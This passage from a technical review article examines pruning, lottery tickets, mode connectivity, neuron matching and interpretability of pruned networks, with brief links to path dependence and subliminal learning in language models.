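Some of that drop came from the later subnetworks being more accurate, since two networks that both label a picture correctly agree on it. At step 0, each copy mislabelled about 11% of the pictures, or 1,100. Two copies would therefore disagree on at most 2,200 pictures, which would happen if they never failed on the same one. The stable copies had an error of 8.5%, so their maximum was 1,700. The observed disagreement fell from 50% of the maximum to 21%, so the stable copies were more alike than their higher accuracy alone would explain.

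The same figures also give a minimum for how many errors the copies shared. The stable copies made about 850 errors each and disagreed on 350 pictures, so at most 175 of each copy's errors were on pictures the other got right. At least 79% of each copy's errors were therefore on pictures the other also got wrong, compared with at least half for the copies from step 0.

The mask may explain why only the pruned networks became more alike, since the unpruned ones have none. Evci and colleagues found that rewound subnetworks return to the solution their mask came from, so two stable copies may resemble each other because both are relearning that solution.

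Kwok and colleagues did find that unpruned networks with lower barriers had more similar activations. This is compatible with the prediction counts, since two networks can represent images in similar ways and still give different labels to the few that lie close to the border between two classes.

### Identical networks with a barrier between them

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a barrier can appear without any difference in behaviour. Each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero and passes it on:

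output = a₁ × max(0, w₁x) + a₂ × max(0, w₂x)

Suppose a network computes the absolute value of a number, using one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, gives a second network that computes the same function, but averaging the weights of the two networks gives one that returns zero for every input.

| Network | w₁ | w₂ | a₁ | a₂ | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
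|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reordered twin | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same trick works on a layer of any size. Let W₁ hold the weights entering the layer, b the constants added to each neuron's sum, and W₂ the weights leaving it. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the neurons:

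W₁ → PW₁,  b → Pb,  W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The output stays the same because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately and Pᵀ restores the original order. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million possible orders, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a figure of about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for a whole ResNet-50.

Two networks trained from different random weights will almost certainly have their neurons in different orders, so we can infer little about their behaviour from a barrier between them until we match their neurons. This is less of a problem for two copies of one checkpoint, which start with their neurons in the same order. Kwok and colleagues couldn't remove the barriers between such copies by reordering neurons.

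Neuron order can affect whether two solutions are connected, even by a curved path. The toy network described earlier returns its input when its two weights multiply to 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) both work, but on any path between them each weight has to pass through zero, which makes the product 0 and the network fail. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies the same kind of disconnection in larger linear networks with invertible weight matrices. It proves that reordering the neurons connects the solutions when the hidden layers have at least two neurons.

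### Do all training runs end in one region?

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) made what they acknowledged was a bold conjecture, that neuron order accounts for nearly all the barriers between separately trained networks. They proposed that if a network is wide enough, then for almost any two solutions found by SGD, the neurons of one can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between them.

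They proved something similar for untrained networks with a single hidden layer. For h hidden neurons and d inputs, there is very probably a reordering for which the mixture's output differs from the mixture of the two outputs by no more than about:

h^(−1/(2d + 4))

This bound shrinks to zero as the layer widens, but extremely slowly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is −1/1,572, and halving the bound would take about 2 to the power of 1,572 times as many neurons. The proof shows how reordering could work in principle, but not that it works at any realistic width.

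Testing the conjecture on trained networks is difficult because there are too many ways to order the neurons to try them all. Even with a single hidden layer, the practical limit is 16 neurons, which have about 2 × 10¹³ orders. Entezari and colleagues instead shuffled the neurons of one trained network many times to create a population for which the conjecture is true by construction. They then compared the barriers in this population with those between separately trained networks, using more than 3,000 trained networks.

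The two populations behaved alike. In shallow networks, barriers rose and then fell as the layers became wider, and they rose sharply as the networks became deeper. Entezari and colleagues call this similarity strong evidence for the conjecture, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because averaging two networks whose neurons don't correspond can ruin the result whether the neurons are in a different order or have learned different things. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the barrier in training error was 0.8975, so close to the 0.9 error of random guessing that any two populations would look alike.

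They also searched for good orders with simulated annealing, a randomized trial-and-error method. It removed the barrier between fully connected MNIST networks with one layer, and between some with two or four. It didn't reduce the barriers between VGG networks or ResNets, perhaps because no suitable order existed or because the search missed it.

Later theory suggests that widening a network doesn't always lower the barrier left after reordering its neurons. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, analysed two-layer networks trained to imitate another network and found that the barrier fell, rose and fell again as the layer widened, a pattern called double descent.

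### Matching the neurons

*Git Re-Basin* made the search much more effective with three matching methods:

- Activation matching shows both networks the same pictures and pairs the neurons that respond most alike.
- Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no pictures. Reordering one layer changes which weights to compare in the next, so the program finds the best order for one layer at a time and repeats until nothing improves.
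- The slowest method uses training to look for an order that gives a low loss halfway between the two networks.

All three removed the barrier between separately trained MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between ResNet-20s of normal width, but it fell to zero when Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks much wider. This was the first time anyone had connected separately trained ResNets this way. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

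The result at normal width matters most here because much of the evidence on early training came from ResNet-20. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that their methods may have missed a good order, or that the narrower networks may differ in some way that reordering can't undo. They concede that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, since a failed search doesn't rule out a better order.

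Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions that no reordering of their units can connect. SGD doesn't normally find such solutions, so connectivity after matching must depend on how networks train as well as on their architecture. They couldn't find orders that connected networks early in training, but connectivity emerged gradually as training went on.

Another of their experiments shows that networks can learn different things and still mix well. They trained one ResNet-20 on 20% of the CIFAR-100 images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and a second on the opposite shares. After weight matching, a mixture of the two networks' weights had a lower test loss on all 100 classes than either one alone, although its accuracy was no better. Each network had trained on four times as many images from one half of the classes as from the other, so their strengths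 must have differed.

### Pairs and groups

Connecting solutions in pairs is not enough to show that they all lie in one region. Suppose we reorder the units of networks B and C so that each network is linearly connected to A. There may still be a loss barrier between B and C, and removing it might require reordering C in a way that creates a barrier between C and A.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls the pairwise version weak linear connectivity and argues that existing evidence supports only this version. The strong version requires a single ordering of each network's neurons that connects it to all the other networks at once. As preliminary evidence that this may be possible, the paper reports that barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider. Crisostomi presents a method that aligns a collection of networks in a shared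 order instead of choosing one as the reference.

The 2024 paper also found that a single reordering of one network's neurons can align it with another network throughout a sequence of training or pruning steps. When this works, the roles of the neurons must correspond in a similar way throughout. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a related result by Benzing and colleagues, who used a reordering found at the end of training to connect two networks at initialization. The random starting weights may therefore already influence which role each neuron takes on.

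### How a mixture loses its signal

Matching alone rarely removes the barrier between deep networks of ordinary width. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of the remaining barrier to variance collapse, a drop in the variance of activations when the weights of two networks are interpolated.

The calculation starts with one matched pair of neurons in the first layer. Before the nonlinear function, the corresponding neuron in the average network produces exactly the average of their two outputs. If both outputs have the same variance and their correlation is r, then:

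variance in the average network = (0.5 + 0.5r) × original variance

Averaging two neurons with equal variance and correlation r leaves (1 + r)/2 of that variance, so perfectly correlated neurons lose none. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70%. The formula doesn't strictly apply to deeper layers, but if every layer kept only 70% of the variance it received, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In an averaged 35-layer MNIST network, the later neurons gave almost the same output for every image, so the network could no longer distinguish the images.

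REPAIR rescales and shifts the interpolated network's activations so that their mean and spread match those of the original networks. Applied after aligning the two networks' neurons, it cut the barrier between two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from 76 to 20 percentage points. It cut the barrier between ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 1.5 points.

Much of the barrier between matched networks therefore comes from variance lost in averaging, which a simple correction can restore. The loss does reflect a real difference between the networks, since perfectly correlated neurons would lose no variance, but in a deep network a moderate difference is enough to make the averaged network fail completely. The height of a barrier is a poor guide to how much two networks differ, and REPAIR can bring it close to zero without making the matched neurons any more alike.

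Matching is even harder for Transformers. An attention layer uses the product of two weight matrices to determine how much each word in a text should influence the others. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves that product unchanged. Two Transformers can therefore compute the same function with weights that can't be matched by reordering neurons, which is all *Git Re-Basin* does. Its code can handle attention layers, but its published tests are on image classifiers.

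### Moving a mask to another network

Neuron order also helps explain why a pruning mask fails on new random weights. Adnan and colleagues found that reordering the mask to suit the new network, which had helped in ResNet-20, also helped in ResNet-50 on ImageNet at every sparsity they tested.

Width mattered here, as it did in *Git Re-Basin*. The Calgary group trained ResNet-20 at 1, 4, 8 and 16 times its normal width. In the wider versions, the barriers between the two full networks were lower after matching, and subnetworks with reordered masks came closer to the accuracy of the original ticket. This supports the idea that the mask had failed partly because it kept connections belonging to the wrong neurons.

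Reordering brought the new subnetworks into nearly the same low-loss region as the original ticket's solution, with only a small loss barrier between them, but they did not all compute the same thing. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, individual tickets were more accurate on average than individual new subnetworks, but combining the answers of several new subnetworks gave higher accuracy than combining those of several tickets. The new subnetworks, which came from different random weights, made more varied mistakes than the tickets did.

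### What a mixture does layer by layer

A flat line could hide all sorts of changes inside the network. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) examines the activations along the line, both for copies of one run and for separately trained networks with matched neurons. In connected pairs, it finds that nearly every layer satisfies an approximate rule:

activations of the mixture ∝ α × activations of the first network + (1 − α) × activations of the second

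The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the mixture's activations may be weaker overall, as variance collapse would make them.

Mixing weights doesn't guarantee that the rule holds. Suppose a neuron's sum is 2 in one network and −2 in the other, so its outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1. But averaging the first-layer weights gives a sum of 0 and an output of 0. The rule can hold only if such conflicts are rare or have little effect.

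This is a closer relation than equal error rates because it describes how the networks' internals combine, but it doesn't require the networks to have the same features. If a neuron in one network responds to stripes and spots, and its partner in the other responds to stripes and checks, the matching neuron in the mixture can respond strongly to stripes and weakly to spots and checks. Connected networks can therefore disagree on some pictures while their mixture remains accurate.

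### Barriers between different strategies

The strongest evidence that barriers can reflect differences in behaviour comes from text classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied versions of BERT fine-tuned on three tasks, including MNLI, which involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another. They found large barriers between some pairs of models, although researchers had generally expected fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model to be linearly connected.

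The MNLI models came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which had found that models with similar scores on ordinary test sentences could behave very differently on a test called HANS. HANS checks for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows from any sentence that contains all its words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model using this shortcut would answer that it does.

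Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best when this shortcut gave the wrong answer and the five that did worst, and measured loss and accuracy along the lines between pairs of them. The models that relied on the shortcut were well connected to one another but poorly connected to those that didn't. The fine-tuned models fell into connected groups that corresponded to different strategies.

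Differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the barriers, since fine-tuning began from pretrained weights in which the neurons already had established functions. But comparing only the five best and five worst models maximizes the contrast, and it can't show how well a barrier would identify the strategy of a model between those extremes.

The finding also shows a weakness in the prediction counts from Frankle and colleagues, who compared the copies on ordinary training and test pictures. Networks with different strategies may give the same answers on those pictures, so two disconnected copies of ResNet-20 could differ in ways that only specially designed pictures would reveal.

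*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) looks for such differences by changing the input. By the paper's definition, two networks use similar mechanisms if the same changes leave their answers unaffected. For example, a network that recognizes ships by their shape should give the same answer when a road replaces the sea, while a network that relies on the water may not.

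Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks without a linear connection must use different mechanisms. Taken literally, the claim is contradicted by the two-neuron example, in which a network and a copy with its neurons reordered respond identically to every change in the input but aren't linearly connected. The claim makes sense only after the neurons have been matched. Between networks that relied on different cues, Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. However, Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a suitable order doesn't prove that none exists.

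If similar mechanisms always produced a connection, a barrier would be evidence of different mechanisms, but a missing barrier wouldn't establish similar ones, because it could have other causes. So we can't conclude that fine-tuning changed nothing just because the fine-tuned network remains connected to its original. Lubana and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network relying on a misleading cue. They propose a method that uses connectivity to change which cues a network relies on, and test it on several synthetic datasets.

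### Does the outcome depend on the path?

These results bear on whether training is path-dependent, a question in AI safety. Training is path-dependent if incidental details, such as the order of the data, can produce systems that behave differently. If it isn't, developers could carefully study one training run and learn what to expect from others with the same data and settings.

Some people have suggested that training is roughly path-independent if it always produces linearly connected networks. By that test, training is path-dependent from step 0 for most of the image classifiers studied here, and path-independent once they are stable.

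But the test can fail in both directions. It would count two runs as path-dependent if they learned the same function with differently ordered neurons. Stable copies of ResNet-20 would count as path-independent, although they disagree on about as many pictures as unstable copies do. The BERT results are better evidence of path dependence because the researchers measured a difference in behaviour as well as a barrier. A developer worried about how a model will behave in unusual situations can check directly by training it several times and comparing the results on tests like HANS. Barriers could then help show when in training the runs diverged.

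### Is a shared starting point enough?

A similar argument concerns subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model trained to like owls could pass on this preference to a student model through such data. The transfer failed when the two models came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, a forum post, suggests that a shared initialization gives the two models the same winning ticket and a low-loss straight line between them, along which the student can move towards the teacher.

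As the post says, the straight line between two networks often stays at low loss if they share an early part of training. Sharing only the initialization is usually not enough, though the post describes the shared part as "most naturally the same random initialization". Of the five unpruned networks that Frankle and colleagues copied at step 0, only LeNet stayed connected. The post also quotes a summary of their work that says networks become stable early in training but not at initialization.

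The argument is more plausible for the language models in question, because they share pretrained weights and not just a random initialization. Kwok and colleagues found almost no barriers when they disturbed fully pretrained image classifiers at the start of fine-tuning. Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee a connection, though, as the BERT models with different strategies show.

A low-loss line also wouldn't explain why the student moves towards the teacher, since a flat path has no slope to push it either way. The push has to come from training on the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small step of such training moves the student towards the teacher if the two share an initialization. Their proof doesn't require a winning ticket or a flat line, but according to the post, a single step can't account for the whole effect.

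Shared weights may matter for the simpler reason that they put corresponding neurons in the same positions. An update that encodes a trait in the teacher would then have a similar effect in the student, just as a pruning mask works better on a new network once the neuron orders match. The post suggests possible tests, such as giving the student new random weights in only some layers, or copying only the teacher's mask into a fresh network. Another test would be to take teachers and students from several checkpoints of one training run. If transfer depends on linear connectivity, it should begin to work at about the step where copies of the checkpoint become stable.

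## What do pruned networks reveal about features and circuits?

To find out what a pruned network has learned, researchers also look at which features it represents and which connections compute them, since accuracy, error barriers and prediction counts don't identify those features or connections.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as stripes, a wheel or the colour red. In the simplest case, one neuron responds to one feature, and a researcher can identify the feature from the pictures that activate the neuron most. A circuit is a set of connected neurons and weights that carries out one part of the network's computation. For example, a wheel detector and a window detector might feed a car detector.

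Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Two neurons can represent three features if stripes activate only the first neuron, wheels only the second, and fur both. A picture with stripes and wheels then produces the same activations as one with fur, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together. Superposition also makes a network hard to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several features.

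If a network's accuracy doesn't depend on 80% of its weights, pruning them might leave clearer features and smaller circuits.

### Does pruning make neurons easier to interpret?

Pruning might clear away clutter, or it might force a network to fit its features into fewer weights and make them harder to recognize. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested these possibilities on ResNet-50 with ImageNet. They used iterative magnitude pruning with an early rewind point, so that each pruned network could learn new features almost from the start.

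They measured interpretability by network dissection, which looks for units that respond to a recognizable concept. (A unit here is one filter applied across the whole picture.) The method uses pictures with labels for individual pixels, and compares the area where a unit is most active with the area that carries a given label:

overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

Suppose a unit is highly active on 300 pixels, 500 pixels are labeled "dog", and 100 pixels are in both areas. The overlap is the 100 shared pixels divided by the 700 pixels in either area, or 0.14. Anything above 0.05 counts as interpretable, so this unit would count as a dog detector even though 200 of its 300 highly active pixels lie outside the dog.

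Pruning never made the three networks tested more interpretable. In the last group of layers, which has 2,048 units, the number of interpretable units stayed about level until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually, as did accuracy. The number of different concepts followed the same pattern in all three networks. Concepts such as objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones.

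Many units also kept their roles. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those, or roughly 56% of the original group, responded to the same concept as before. This fits the evidence that rewound subnetworks relearn an old solution. But Frankle and Bau didn't compare this overlap with the overlap between two unpruned networks trained from the same rewind point, so we can't tell how much came from the mask and how much from the shared early weights.

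Network dissection examines units one at a time, so it can miss features spread over several units. A later study, *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024), instead scored units by how similar their most activating pictures were, and also found no benefit from pruning. It reports a correlation of only 0.092 between that score and the share of weights removed. However, a network that only distinguishes colours could score well on this measure while classifying almost at random.

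A mask can create simple features without any retraining. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) pruned a network in stages, rewinding the remaining weights to initialization each time. After rewinding, some units already responded to simple concepts such as colours. This may partly explain why supermasks improve the accuracy of untrained networks.

### Which inputs survive pruning?

A mask is easier to interpret when each input has a known meaning. In a simple video game, for example, one input might record whether an enemy occupies a particular square. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used tasks of this kind to see which inputs stay connected after pruning. They trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and receives rewards. After each round of pruning, they rewound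 the remaining weights to step 0 and found that they didn't need a later rewind point.

Vischer and colleagues pruned a network that plays a maze game in which the player collects coins while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. The network receives 1,200 yes-or-no inputs, one for each of six kinds of object in each of 200 squares. Pruning disconnected many inputs completely, including those for enemies in squares that the enemies never enter. When the researchers trained an unpruned network on only the remaining inputs, it learned the game as quickly as one that received all 1,200.

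Pruning kept a small, sensible set of inputs in other tasks too.

| Task | What stayed connected |
|---|---|
| Space Invaders, simplified | Enemy bullets one step away from the player |
| Freeway, simplified | For the slowest car, only the positions that leave just enough time to react |
| Cart-Pole, balancing a pole on a moving cart | The pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the cart's position or velocity |
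| Acrobot, swinging up a two-part pendulum | The angular velocities of both parts, but not their angles |

In fully connected networks, most of the advantage came from the mask. Vischer and colleagues found that shuffling the surviving weights within each layer did little harm, but shuffling the mask as well did much more. In convolutional networks, the original weights mattered more. Networks trained to imitate an expert player could be pruned further than those learning from rewards, perhaps because they didn't have to explore.

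These masks don't directly measure how important an input is. The researchers removed the smallest weights across the whole network, and a common initialization method gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs, so those layers lose more weights. Cart-Pole and Acrobot have few inputs, so the first layer starts with larger weights and loses fewer of them. On these tasks, making the first layer's initial weights ten times smaller helped pruning find the unnecessary inputs reliably.

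If pruning disconnects an input, that shows only that the pruned network can do the task without it. The full network may have used the cart's position even though the task doesn't require it. The method works because the inputs have known meanings, so the masks of deeper layers are much harder to interpret this way.

### A toy network with readable features

Nobody has a complete list of an image classifier's features, so researchers can't check which ones a ticket preserves. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) avoid this problem by choosing a task whose features they know in advance. The input is a list of true-or-false variables, and the network has to detect whether at least one of several clauses holds. Each clause consists of four variables, say 2, 5, 7 and 12, and holds when all four are true.

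The network first mixes the variables using a matrix C₀, which stands in for the earlier layers of a deeper network. A hidden layer with weights W₁ processes these mixtures, and the output layer adds up the hidden neurons' results, giving some a positive weight and others a negative one. W₁ shows no visible structure because its weights apply to mixtures. The product of the two matrices gives the effective weight from each original variable to each neuron:

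C₁ = W₁C₀

This is the feature map. It has one row per neuron, and each row contains four numbers for every clause.

Training produces regular patterns of signs in these groups of four, which Bebchuk and Shavit call codes. Neurons with a positive output weight develop the code (+, +, +, +), so they respond most strongly when all four variables are true and provide evidence for the clause. Neurons with a negative output weight develop codes with one plus and three minuses. A neuron with the code (+, −, −, −), for example, responds when the first variable is true and the others are not, which provides evidence against the clause. A neuron can carry codes for several clauses at once, so the network shows superposition on a small scale.

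The distance to a code is the number of entries that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. Suppose a neuron has these four numbers for a clause:

(0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 0.6)

It is at distance 1 from (+, +, +, +) because only the third entry has the wrong sign. If training raises that entry to 0.4, the distance falls to 0 and the neuron has an exact code. If the neuron's output weight were negative, the original numbers would be at distance 2 from the nearest code, (+, −, −, −), which differs from them in the second and fourth signs. These numbers are invented. Bebchuk and Shavit call a place in the feature map "near" if its distance is at most 1.

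### Why removing one weight changes a whole row

Each weight in W₁ applies to a mixture of variables, so it contributes to many entries in its neuron's row of the feature map. The table shows an invented neuron with three weights and their contributions to one clause.

| Weight | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
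| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

With all three weights, the neuron is at distance 1 from (+, +, +, +). Removing the two smallest weights changes all four entries in the row to 0.5 without any training, which gives an exact code. It also changes the neuron's entries for other clauses and may destroy some of its codes there.

In a run that Bebchuk and Shavit present as representative, they took a mask that kept the largest 25% of the trained network's W₁ weights and applied it to the initial W₁ weights. The network gained more codes than it lost, and its accuracy reached 0.856 before any further training. They offer this as an explanation for supermasks. Training the masked network raised its accuracy to 0.963, compared with 0.978 for the full network.

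A mask therefore selects features already in the untrained network and also changes the features from which sparse training starts. The result depends on both the mask and the initial weights.

### What the ticket preserves

Their main comparison used a hidden layer of 32 neurons with 16 inputs each, or 512 weights. They trained the full network and kept half of each neuron's weights, chosen by a score modelled on an older pruning method that uses second derivatives. They then reset the weights they had kept to their values at initialization or at epoch 10, and trained the sparse network with the mask fixed. As a control, they kept a random half of each neuron's initial weights. They also compared an unpruned 16-neuron network, which had the same number of hidden-layer weights as the sparse networks.

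The table gives averages over five random seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix. The last column shows how many of the places where each network ended up with a code were already near that code before training with the mask began or, for unpruned networks, before any training.

| Network | Hidden-layer weights | Test accuracy | Full network's codes recovered | Eventual codes already near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
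| 16 neurons, unpruned | 256 | 0.707 | – | 60.9% |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 20% | 54.6% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from initialization | 256 | 0.767 | 53% | 69.3% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 54% | 78.9% |
| 32 neurons, unpruned | 512 | 0.771 | – | 59.4% |

Spreading 256 weights over twice as many neurons raised accuracy even when the mask was random. Using the trained network to choose the weights added another 3 percentage points, bringing accuracy within the margin of error of the full network's.

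At initialization, the ticket had more near-codes than the random mask in the places where training would later complete them. The overall share was almost the same: 37.0% of all places in the feature map were near a code under the random mask and 37.1% under the ticket's mask. The total number of near-codes therefore doesn't explain the ticket's advantage.

This is partly expected, since the researchers derived the ticket's mask from a network already trained from the same initial weights. It agrees with the geometric account, in which a mask carries information from the end of training back to the beginning. In the toy network, that information can also be described in terms of features.

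The toy network is less useful for explaining why deeper networks need a later rewind point. Rewinding to epoch 10 instead of initialization brought more places close to their eventual codes, but raised accuracy by only 0.002. The toy network's ticket already succeeds from initialization, whereas ResNet-20's tickets fail from step 0 under its usual training recipe. The toy network's mask also removed only half the weights, in a single step, which is a far smaller fraction than in the most informative ResNet-20 experiments.

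Bebchuk and Shavit also tested whether they could use the feature map to find a good mask early in training. At several points in the first 20 epochs, they ranked places by how close they were to a code and how far they had moved towards it, then kept the weights that best supported the highest-ranked places. The resulting tickets were only slightly more accurate than tickets made by keeping the largest weights at the same epoch, but they recovered considerably more exact codes. The accuracy advantage nearly vanished in networks with 128 or 256 neurons, where every method did well. The ranking also requires knowing the clauses, and nobody has an equivalent list for CIFAR-10.

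### Why a code reappears on another neuron

The recovery figures of 20% and 53% include only codes that appear on the same neuron as in the full network. Many of the other codes reappear on different neurons. The output layer sums the neurons' outputs, so a clause's code can work on any neuron whose output weight has the right sign.

Training moves codes because they interfere with one another. A neuron with codes for four clauses responds to variables from all four, so its output is weaker evidence for any one of them. In the toy network, codes that started nearly complete were more likely to disappear from crowded neurons. In the representative run, one neuron started with the code for variables 2, 5, 7 and 12 and would have ended up with four codes if it had kept that one, but training moved it to another neuron and left three.

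Bebchuk and Shavit found consistently higher recovery when they checked whether the same code for the same clause appeared in any neuron, rather than in the same neuron. They conclude that a ticket preserves a compatible collection of codes, which training can arrange in more than one way.

The methods for matching neurons between two networks wouldn't undo such a move, because they reorder whole neurons, and here one code moves while the neuron's other codes stay where they are. Two networks could therefore represent the same features even if no reordering of neurons makes their weights correspond closely.

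Bebchuk and Shavit's result concerns small networks that evaluate Boolean formulas, and they compare it to a drug that cures cancer in mice. In other networks, they expect a mask to create a new set of starting features and training to sharpen some of them, but they don't expect the same sign codes to appear. Some trained networks also contained mixed patterns that their account doesn't fully explain, and they haven't worked out how to turn a list of promising places into the best choice of weights. In larger networks, researchers would first have to estimate the features, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations down into simpler parts.

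### Equal accuracy, different answers

A pruned network can keep its accuracy and still get different pictures wrong, just as two copies of one training run can.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences by training 30 networks at each of several sparsities. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training and didn't rewind. For each test picture, they compared the 30 pruned networks' most common label with that of 30 unpruned networks. They also tested whether accuracy on each class changed more or less than overall accuracy. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test pictures.

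| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Pictures with a different usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Pruning half the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but in 170 classes the change differed from the average. The classes that lost accuracy relative to the average lost more than the others gained, so pruning mainly reduced accuracy on a small part of the data.

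Compression may not have caused the smallest effects in the table. The test for each class had a 5% threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. Storing the weights with 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 58 uneven classes and more relabelled pictures than removing 30% of the weights did. Ordinary variation between groups of training runs could explain most of the results at 30% pruning, but not those at 70% or 90%.

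The relabelled pictures were hard even for unpruned networks, which correctly labelled 39.8% of a sample of them, compared with 81.2% of a sample of the rest. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 pictures from both groups. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the relabelled pictures and 9% of the others. They found several objects in 59% of the relabelled pictures and 40% of the others. Some of the disagreement between pruned and unpruned networks therefore involves pictures with no single right answer.

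Pruning also made networks less robust to changes in the images. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were 40% less accurate, in relative terms, than unpruned networks on images with one kind of added noise, and 8% less accurate on images with altered brightness. Their ordinary test accuracy was only about 5% lower by the same measure, so it was a poor indicator of the larger drop.

These networks are not lottery tickets, and those with 90% of their weights removed were clearly less accurate than the full network. Rewound tickets may resemble the original more closely, since they tend to relearn an old solution. Even so, a ticket that matches the full network's accuracy on one set of pictures may still give different answers on some of them, and may respond differently to unusual pictures.

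The same problem affects compressed language models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression changed many answers from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed almost the same. They recommend counting these "flips" as well as reporting accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies how the number of flips relates to shifts in a model's output probabilities.

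The format of a test also affects whether it detects what pruning has damaged. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines questions that a language model could answer before pruning, both with and without a list of choices. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer without the list but still picked it from the list, so a multiple-choice test would miss the loss. In smaller Qwen models, pruning more often removed the ability to recognize the answer as well.

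### Trainable subnetworks and circuits

A lottery ticket has to be retrained before it can do the task, so its success shows what a smaller network could learn. To test a circuit, researchers instead keep the trained weights and check whether that part of the network can still produce the behaviour they want to explain. If it can, the circuit helps to explain what the original network is doing.

In Bebchuk and Shavit's representative run, accuracy fell to 0.725 when they applied the 25% mask to the trained weights without further training. The same mask reached 0.963 after rewinding and retraining. The connections therefore made a good ticket, but they couldn't match the full network's performance with their trained values alone.

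*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cites the lottery ticket hypothesis to support the assumption that a small part of a network carries out its algorithm. That support is indirect at best, because retraining changes the weights. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that pruning has brought only limited progress in making networks interpretable.

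Research on grokking has produced examples of both kinds of subnetwork. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied a task with 40 inputs, each either 1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three.

Researchers trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest group that still gave the full network's answers. This group was large before the network could generalize. Afterwards, it contained six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons had started growing rapidly shortly before the jump in accuracy.

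Merrill and colleagues didn't retrain the small group of neurons, so it behaves like a circuit and shows which neurons determined the answers at that point. They also speculate about how it works, based on its size. Three binary inputs have eight possible combinations, and eight neurons could each recognize one of them. It's also possible to construct a solution with six neurons.

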